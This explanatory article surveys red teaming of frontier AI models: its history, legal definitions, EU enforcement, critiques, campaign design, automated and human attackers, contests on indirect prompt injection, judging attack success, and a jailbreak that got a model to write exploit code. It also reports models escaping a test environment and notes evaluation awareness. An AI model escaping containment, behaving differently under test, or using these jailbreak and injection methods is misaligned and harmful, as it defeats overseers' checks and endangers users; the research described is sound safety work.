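# Red teaming in frontier AI labs as trial and error, and its limits

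## What red teaming is and how AI developers adopted it

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures the owner can fix. Soldiers and computer-security specialists did it for decades before anyone tried it on artificial intelligence. In AI, the attackers may be the developer's own staff, outside experts, paid members of the public or other AI models. They mostly try to get a model to produce something it should not, such as abuse, private data or help with a weapon. Red teaming has become routine at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

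Red teaming is a trial-and-error loop of trying a system, observing what goes wrong, correcting it, and trying again. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal similarly, as identifying the ways a system fails to work as intended and then finding "fixes for the breaks". Most products go through some such loop once customers have them, and the customers suffer the consequences of the errors. Red teaming starts the loop before public use, when only the testers encounter the failures, provided the test stays contained. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, note that red teaming emerged early as a key way of evaluating generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound.

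A joint project of OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, is a clear example of the trial-and-error loop. OpenAI had built safeguards against biological misuse into its systems. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent harmful output or action, such as training the model to refuse or a filter that blocks certain answers. By OpenAI's account, the institute's team searched prototype systems for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the team tested them again. The company also switched off some protections during the tests so that the team could probe parts of the system separately.

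Red teaming is a search for failures. It differs from an evaluation, which is a fixed test with a scoring rule that developers can repeat on each new model. A clean result, in which testers find no failure of the kind they sought, is harder to interpret than a discovered failure, because the failure may be absent, rare, or somewhere the team did not look. The model may also have recognized that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and this may have changed its behavior.

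The loop can continue after release. Deployment means putting a model to actual use, either within the company or among the public, and developers can do it more or less cautiously. In a beta test, they give an unfinished product to a limited group of real users and learn from how they use it. In a staged release, they widen access in steps, using what they have observed to decide each step. If things go badly, they can do a rollback, which means withdrawing the released model or update and restoring the earlier version. Much of what outsiders know about a model's testing comes from its system card, a document in which the developer reports the tests and the known risks at release.

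### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red teaming" during the Cold War for exercises in which some of its own people played the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the home side. Assigning someone to argue the opposing side is a much older practice. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, includes the Catholic Church's devil's advocate among the precursors of red teaming. It sorts the established practice into three types: arguing against the dominant view, acting out an attack or a failure, and probing a real system for weaknesses.

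Computer security mainly adopted the probing. Singh and colleagues tell part of this history through hackers, whom governments and the press treated as criminals in the 1980s. By 1998 senators in Washington were asking a hacker group, L0pht, to explain why computer security had to improve, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws. Software firms had meanwhile moved to "perpetual beta", releasing products sooner with less testing and relying on users to report problems. So when the technology industry turned to generative AI, it was already used to hiring people to break into its systems and leaving the public to find the remaining flaws.

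In security work, a penetration tester looks for exploitable holes in a given system, while a red team also examines the organization around it, including its staff and procedures. In AI, the network still matters, since someone can steal a model or poison its data, but the model's outputs also became a target, and for many teams the main one. Whether an intruder read a protected file is a matter of fact, but people have to judge whether a paragraph of text is harmful, and they disagree. Harm can also occur without an attacker, because an ordinary user can ask an ordinary question and receive a dangerous answer. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Another pointed out that companies used to police what their users wrote and are now responsible for text that their own models generate.

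AI developers still had good reasons to borrow the method. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input and can produce almost any output, and its developers do not fully know what is in the training data. Nobody can list every possible failure in advance and test for each one. Developers can instead give the model to inventive opponents, who look for failures that such a list would miss.

Some security professionals resent AI developers' borrowing of the term. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," one told the same researchers, explaining that the job was to tell the client it needed a risk assessment. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that a broad exercise in critical thinking has narrowed into a hunt for flaws in models.

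### Three definitions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, published *What is Red Teaming?* that same year. The paper defines red teaming as any structured way of probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The Forum adds that the process is iterative. In this trial-and-error loop, findings set the priorities for larger-scale measurement, developers put mitigations in place, and they then rerun the evaluations to learn whether the mitigations worked.

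The Forum's definition leaves the method of probing almost entirely open, and its four examples from members vary widely. At Microsoft, more than 20 employees, including lawyers and policy staff, explored an early version of GPT-4 to see what it would do. DeepMind had one language model write about half a million test questions for another. OpenAI recruited outside specialists from about a dozen fields, and Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on one question, whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Finding no problems would therefore mean something quite different in each of these exercises.

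President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave the term an official meaning in US policy: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws could be discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations or risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that this definition is broader than the one used in security, because the order describes adversarial methods only as the usual way of doing the work. A structured test without any attack would also qualify. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists other questions the definition left open: which risks red teaming can be expected to catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how to document and report the findings, and whether the exercise is enough on its own. The definition also leaves out fixing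 the flaws and retesting the system.

OpenAI has used both definitions. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, repeated the Forum's sentence word for word. Nine months later, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quoted the order's definition instead and treated red teaming as an umbrella term whose methods, goals and outputs differ between industry, universities and government.

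Their paper is more precise about purposes and lists four. Outside testers discover new risks, as when they found that GPT-4o's speech mode would sometimes imitate the user's own voice. They also stress-test mitigations. One group found a category of inputs that got past the defenses against sexual images in the image generator DALL·E, and OpenAI reinforced those defenses before launch. Outside testers also bring expertise the company lacks, and they provide independent assessment, which should make the results easier to trust. This last purpose is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, since the company chooses the testers, sets the first priorities and decides which version of the model they see. The paper also gives no rule for how much testing is enough.

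### Adoption, from Tay to the executive order

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said afterward that it had stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions but had overlooked this kind of attack. The trial that exposed the error therefore took place in public, as did the correction.

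Microsoft set up a dedicated AI red team in 2018 to look for offensive and false content as well as security holes. OpenAI released its text model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. In 2020, it led academic and non-profit partners in writing a report that presented red teaming as an institutional means of scrutinizing AI systems.

The practice took its present shape in 2022 with three publications, which Singh and colleagues list in order. In February, DeepMind introduced automated red teaming, in which one language model generates attacks on another. In April, OpenAI described how invited experts had looked for bias, harassment and explicit content in DALL·E 2. In August, Anthropic reported on attacks by crowdworkers and released 38,961 of them as a dataset. All three appeared before ChatGPT came out that November, so developers were red teaming generative models before the general public used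 them much and before any government had asked for it.

GPT-4 was the first widely known case. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the model's release, and eventually recruited 41 researchers and professionals in areas such as chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. Over several rounds, they tested early versions of the model and then versions with safeguards under development. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI reduced the risk in many of the areas the experts had flagged, though some risks remained, and the exercise was not "a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". OpenAI included the results in the GPT-4 system card.

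In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would submit their models to a public red-teaming event. On July 21 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. The first, which carried no penalty if broken, was to have people inside and outside each company red team its models for misuse, societal risks and dangers to national security.

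AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran the public event in August at DEF CON, the largest annual computer-security conference. It was a scored competition in which participants tried to make models from eight developers fail in 21 ways, including factual error, bias and misdirection. It produced an open dataset of the conversations that had elicited harmful content. It was a limited test of the models because participants had less than an hour, and Feffer and colleagues found that crowds under time pressure tend to pursue the failures that are easiest to trigger, so harder ones may go untested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes a later assessment that drew on the event to argue that red teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" that arise once AI is in use in society. Singh and colleagues give such events more credit as public education, because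 people learned firsthand how the systems fail.

The executive order followed in October. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) summarizes it as requiring developers of high-risk models to disclose their red-teaming results and NIST to write rigorous guidelines for red teaming. It was the first time a US president had attached an obligation to the practice. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The revocation removed the federal basis for the reporting duty.

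Developers had started red teaming before the order and continued after it. In early 2025, CSET's researchers wrote that the administration was putting innovation and infrastructure ahead of safety, but they still expected red teaming to remain fundamental to understanding what AI systems can do. The US government returned to testing before release in 2026, with a voluntary arrangement for government access to new models. In a separate guide to designing such tests, CSET found red teaming in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also found that people carry it out in widely varying ways and that there are few established standards.

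### The European duty

The European Union did make adversarial testing a legal duty, which still stands. The Council of the EU adopted the AI Act on May 21, 2024. Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, applies to the most capable general models; the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate such models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The article thus links finding risks to reducing them, which the American definition did not. It does not specify who should attack the model, for how long, or which findings would disqualify it. A voluntary code of practice specifies some of this, and the phrase "state of the art" makes much of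 the rest depend on good practice at the time.

The duty took effect in two steps. The provisions on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business news service, adds that the office can order a provider to take a model off the market. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency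 requirements*. Those rules are separate from Article 55, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the postponement was still being negotiated, concluded that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

Enforcement has begun modestly. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when enforcement started (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). One outside report, which Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

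Events that summer made the shortage more obvious. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) suggests that by September the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were asking how far the Commission's powers reach once a model has left the test environment. A developer that neglects adversarial testing now runs a legal risk in Europe. It is less certain whether the AI Office could tell careful testing from a well-documented formality, since it has so few staff and there is no agreed measure of adequacy.

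### The charge of "security theater"

Doubts about whether red teaming is adequate arose at the same time as policymakers' interest in it. Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether AI red teaming was security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises from the public record (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON) and sorted 104 research papers by the risks and methods involved. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what to attack or what to report. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data.

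They report that all six exercises found problematic behavior and that none led to a decision against release. Only half resulted in published examples of the behavior, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problem. The release decisions are limited evidence that red teaming has little effect, because six cases are few and the sample probably overrepresents released models, since a company is unlikely to publicize the testing of a model it never ships. Fixing a problem before launch is also a good outcome of red teaming. The complaint about unverifiable fixes is harder to answer, because outsiders can't tell whether a fix worked without a report of the retest.

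From this they concluded that red teaming may be valuable, but that offering it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". Fazelpour and colleagues feared a "rubber stamp" for similar reasons, since a system may appear free of discrimination only because nobody asked the red team to look for it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further and interprets red teaming as partly a performance, a way for companies to show that they already have the danger under control. The public record of what the tests found cannot settle that claim, because it is about motive. Even *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for large public red-teaming programs, grants that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

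Developers have mostly agreed that red teaming cannot assure that a model is safe, but they defend it as a way to discover problems. OpenAI told NIST in February 2024 that red teaming alone cannot quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe the harm would be. The company sees it as a source of "seeds" for later evaluations. After testers find a problem, the developer builds a larger set of examples around it and tests future models on them. Anthropic has likewise called red teaming a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative tests. Feffer and colleagues' own six cases provide the best evidence for this defense, because in each one red teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

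Critics and developers are closer on how useful red teaming is for finding flaws than the phrase "security theater" suggests. An essay in Tech Policy Press argued for the same middle position, treating red teaming's place among audits, impact assessments and incident reporting as the open question. The two sides disagree about what a company may claim, and a regulator accept, on the basis of a red-teaming exercise. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for every exercise, including what level of risk would be acceptable, who is responsible for the fix, and how anyone will check that the fix worked. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI have since conceded part of the point, writing that red teaming needs to come with "externally specified thresholds" and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers.

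## How a red-team campaign is run

A red-team campaign is a bounded effort to test one model, one product or one kind of risk. The fullest public description comes from Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI, and it covers that company's practice, not an industry standard. They divide the work into four steps. The developer picks testers to suit its goals, decides which version of the model they will get, gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their notes, and turns what they send back into data and evaluations.

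### Choosing the harms and the testers

The developer's own staff usually decide what to look for initially, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know what the new model should be able to do. They start with threat modeling, working out who might cause harm with the system, how, and to whom. They then write a few opening questions for each area of testing. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI asks whether the model would make an attack faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. In law and medicine, it asks whether the model is overconfident or invents citations. Outside experts can then add to these questions or refine them.

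Labs choose testers based on the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. Testers' languages, countries and ages matter as well as their professions, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most testing is still in English and that few of the employees who do it know much about linguistics, history, law or ethics.

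CSET points out that all these choices depend on a prediction about how the model will affect the world. If the company does not foresee a harm, it will probably not recruit anyone who would recognize it.

### Choosing the version

Ahmad and colleagues set out what testers can learn from a model at different stages, and each stage has a drawback.

| Version tested | What it can show | What it misses |
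|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can do at base, early enough to plan safeguards | Harder to use and less helpful, so it may understate the model's abilities; unlike the final product |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should; abilities added by later training | The safety of the finished product |
| Before release, full safeguards | How well the system's defenses hold | Possibly the monitoring and account bans that protect the public product |
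| After release | The product as users meet it | Any chance to find the failure before users do |

To test safeguards, CSET suggests that testers could attack versions of the model with and without them side by side, and compare the results to see what the safeguards contribute. The developer also controls how long testers keep their access, which becomes important as the launch date approaches.

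### Instructions and records

Testers receive a description of the model, its known limits, any existing safeguards and the priority areas for testing. OpenAI often lets them explore freely when it is looking for new risks, and may assign a topic and an imagined attacker when it is checking a known one. The interface also influences what testers find. API access lets them send inputs in bulk, the consumer product shows them what an ordinary user would see, and a purpose-built platform can display several answers side by side.

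For each finding, a tester typically records the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. Staff then compare the examples with company policy. Some clearly break it, but others fall under no existing policy, so the company has to write one or change its mind about how the model should behave.

Developers can also use the records to build an evaluation. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones red teamers had written on selected topics. It then used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to check whether the system refused such requests or rewrote them safely. Developers can separately train models on the findings. Reusing the records matters because human campaigns take so much time and money that smaller organizations may be unable to run them at scale.

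Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Findings go out of date as the model changes. Reading abusive material can harm testers, particularly those from marginalized groups. A new jailbreak can leak to people who would misuse it. Testers with research or business interests of their own get a head start. As the model improves, people need more expertise to judge its answers.

### Two campaigns from 2022

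For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers for Anthropic, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a set of five conversations paid $7.50 to $9.50. The workers chatted with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn, workers saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure and produced data for training. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

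The assistant ran on one of twelve models, and the workers did not know which. The models came in three sizes and four types: a plain language model, one prompted with examples of good behavior, one that drafted sixteen answers and showed only the least harmful, and one trained with human preferences as the reward. The preference-trained models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The sixteen-draft models were the hardest to attack, though the researchers thought this was partly because they gave evasive answers.

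Prompting made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers because it had looked effective in their earlier fixed evaluations. They suspected that the fixed test questions were less adversarial than a live opponent. This is good evidence for red teaming, since live attackers exposed a weakness in the safeguard that the fixed tests had not revealed.

The crowd missed some kinds of attack, however. About 50 workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and some of them reused one template over and over because they were paid by the task. No worker tried to get harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a successful type of attack that was not in the released dataset.

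In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced crowdworkers with software. The language model Gopher wrote questions, a chatbot built on Gopher answered them, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7 percent. The researchers then rewarded the attacking model for each offensive reply it provoked. One version succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, but it kept exploiting the same weak spot, and 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible".

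The DeepMind method could find failures that a crowd would have trouble finding or confirming. The researchers compared the chatbot's replies with its training data and found 1,709 replies, about one in 300, that repeated at least thirteen consecutive words from it. In a separate run of 100,000 questions, 3,206 replies contained phone numbers, including real people's cell phone numbers. Anthropic's crowdworkers also tried to extract personal data, but its researchers could not easily tell whether some of the numbers were real. DeepMind's software could also ask the chatbot the same questions about different groups of people and measure which groups it insulted more often, a pattern that no single conversation would show.

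Anthropic's crowdworkers could recognize harms that nobody had built a detector for. Requests for help with lying, cheating and other nonviolent misconduct were among the five most common kinds of attack, and they succeeded more often than cruder kinds. Reviewers also put many attacks under "Other" because they fit no category. DeepMind's classifier for offensive language would have missed a polite answer that gave bad advice. DeepMind also attacked only one chatbot, so it could not determine which kinds of safety training made a model harder to break.

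### Testing for dangerous knowledge

Labs can't rely on crowdworkers or offensive-language classifiers to determine whether instructions for a weapon would work. Ganguli and colleagues raised this problem and suggested bringing in specialist organizations. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes such a campaign, the six-month project with biosecurity experts. The team began by defining which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's help would have to be to pose a threat. A single alarming answer may not be enough to cause harm, which often takes many correct pieces of information in combination.

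The experts learned to jailbreak the model and worked through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that protect the public version. The model could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, infrequently in most areas but more often in some. There were signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that the help to a malicious user was probably small in July 2023 but growing fast, and might become a real danger within two to three years. It also found that changes to training and added filters reduced the harmful output. The company reasonably kept the details secret for safety, but outsiders therefore cannot check how serious the findings were.

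Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-team exercises "end as soon as harmful content appears". Nobody then finds out whether a person could act on the content, or could have got just as far with a search engine. They would measure the difference directly, as a ratio they call harmful capability uplift:

U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it)

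A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning of a new capability. Their design needs to test people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Testing the AI alone shows whether the people contribute anything or only pass on the model's output. Since no one can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, participants would do harmless substitute tasks, and the researchers would have to show that success on these predicts success on the dangerous ones.

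The objection is correct about what eliciting a text can prove, and Anthropic had partly anticipated it. In its 2023 post, the company called a comparison with search engines an important experiment to repeat, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that it has since used the uplift ratio. They still find the existing studies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, too small or lacking proper controls. But they concede that a large trial with human subjects can take months, while models change from week to week. Developers will therefore often need red teaming to find out whether a model can do anything that warrants a trial.

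### Human and automated attackers compared

Automated attacks are much cheaper than human ones. In 2022, Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, and the workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful, so each success cost roughly $4 to $5.50 in pay. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools), reports that generating a successful attack costs $0.10 or less on average. The comparison is rough because the targets and definitions of success differ, but the gap would be wider with experts, who cost far more than crowdworkers.

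Making attacks easy to run does not guarantee wide coverage. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four automated red-teaming services on 46 attack scenarios in ten agent applications, and all four together covered only 18. Part of the reason, according to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), is that many automated methods are strong but search for a single class of jailbreak. Many evaluations also give too little weight to how new and varied the attacks are, which makes it hard to tell a safer model from one that has merely adapted to a familiar test.

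The evidence is mixed on how well automated methods find new attacks. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them never came up in a comparison set of conversations with human attackers. Of the human attackers' questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent in the basic automated run, so the automated run showed more clearly that an innocent question could draw an offensive reply. But Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, point to strategies discovered by people that worked on many models and that automated methods did not find on their own.

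Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's GPT-5 models, among others. On scenarios from a 2025 contest, the model succeeded substantially more often than the human contestants had, although according to a footnote this does not make it better than people in general. Nor does success on known scenarios show that the model can think of new kinds of harm. For that reason, OpenAI's mixed method makes sense, with people writing the first examples and a model generating more like them.

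### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov and colleagues studied how well human-style attacks work as the target becomes more capable. They could not vary a human attacker's ability in controlled steps, so they used language models as stand-ins. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that the models would not refuse to attack, and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

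Better models were better attackers, and average success rose almost in a straight line with the exam score. Scores in the social sciences predicted success better than scores in science and technology, perhaps because a good attacker needs psychological insight. For any given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, the researchers define the gap as

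δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent, where a few points mean a lot. The success rate then follows a simple line:

logit(success rate) = *k*δ + *b*

The median values across targets were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With these values, the formula predicts that an attacker equal to its target succeeds on about 31 percent of the requests, and an attacker one unit behind succeeds on about 7 percent. For a forecast, the researchers assumed a human red teamer with a fixed score of 89.8 percent. The formula predicts that this person would succeed about 11 percent of the time against a target that scores 95 percent, and less often as models improve further.

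If the forecast is right, a clean result from human testers will become weaker evidence of safety, because a more capable attacker, such as another AI model, might still break a system that the testers could not. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out, since anyone can turn it into an attacker.

The forecast depends on some generous assumptions. An exam score is a crude measure of how well a model resists attack, and four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. People also apply what they learn from each exploit to the next problem, which the four methods did not fully capture. The researchers also warned that a model trained to attack might do better than its score suggests. GPT-Red is such a model, so developers may be able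 to keep their automated attackers level with their targets even after human testers fall behind.

### Contests and outside networks

Some developers also let large numbers of outsiders attack their models. The best-known venue is the AI security company Gray Swan's Arena, where people compete for prize money by making models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest on agents, and the submissions were used in open benchmarks and live leaderboards. Later contests focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an agent will read while working.

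In one contest, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of 67,634 submissions, or about one in eight. The organizers disguised the models' names and varied their order so that contestants would not all pick the same target. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a Reflection AI model, lists six rounds of the contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It names the UK's AI Security Institute, a US counterpart, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

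Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with its largest contest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Contestants on the public site attack models with safeguards in place, while vetted testers under nondisclosure agreements sometimes get private access to models without them. A human must direct every agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

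In the first contest, held in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have become much more robust since, and attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, although the Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000. This fits Panfilov and colleagues' forecast only loosely, because Fredrikson blames the technical demands of the job. A company recruiting by credentials would probably have missed the top performer on the original Arena, a lawyer from Melbourne.

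Governments have also recruited widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes a 2024 NIST pilot that enrolled 457 US residents. Their tasks included trying to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, and the top 30 scorers qualified for a later in-person exercise. Singapore's government ran a contest across nine countries and languages, which partly addresses the complaint that most testing is in English.

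Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that many of the riskiest failures call for expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no internal team has. The company gave money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests directly. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), a small sum for a research group. The gifts come without conditions, which protects the labs' independence. But the labs don't have to test anything for Microsoft, so any direct effect on its campaigns will have to come from the specialist network.

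### Scoring and reporting

After the attacks, a judge marks which attempts succeeded. The judge may be a person, a classifier, another language model or just a list of phrases that signal a refusal. The results are usually summarized as the attack success rate, the share of attempts marked successful.

A sound score needs separate judgments of the user's request and the model's answer. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming to developers, makes these judgments. Graders score the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer makes the request look more malicious than a harmless one does. They then score the answer by what the user would still have to supply to do damage. If a model writes a working scanner for security holes, graders rate this as a medium-level finding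 when the request concerned the user's own software, but as critical when it singled out a victim. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask for help with security are defending something.

An automated judge can misjudge whether an attack succeeded if it reads the response without the request. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models to eight automated judges. A human reader found almost no difference between the models, with attack success rates of 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool put the rates at 3.5 and 7.7 percent, which would make Llama 3 look clearly worse. The tool read only the responses and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier ranked the models in the opposite order, mainly because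 it missed fake news and fake reviews, though the difference it found between the models could have been chance.

The human reader was one of the researchers, so the labels are a reference point rather than ground truth. Human judges also disagree. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate the same attacks, agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. A written definition of harm would help, but of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own and 23 gave none.

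An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that some studies count an attack as successful if the best of many attempts works, while others allow a single attempt. Panfilov and colleagues' rates, with up to 25 tries per request, would look alarming next to a single-try rate for the same model. Two rates are comparable only if they are measured with the same definition of success, the same range of harmful requests and the same conditions for the attacker.

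Public reports seldom give enough detail to check this. Ahmad and colleagues say that a developer might disclose which versions it tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and some examples that influenced its decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many campaigns yield only a terse summary in a system card, with too little detail for anyone to reproduce the work. Ganguli and colleagues explained in 2022 that most organizations have a strong incentive to keep their findings private because the findings can embarrass them. Security is a better reason to withhold the attacks than the scoring method. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state their definition of harm, the judge's instructions and version, and the cutoff for success, and a developer could publish most of that without revealing a working attack.

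## How findings are turned into fixes

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the subsequent repair in unusual detail.

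To check how much the finding would help an attacker, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier to block the behavior in the report and sent blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

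The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it does not measure how the model would do against an unreported one. Anthropic itself judged the finding minor, and it had an obvious interest in getting its model back on the market.

Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since published a draft 0-to-4 scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets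 a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise.

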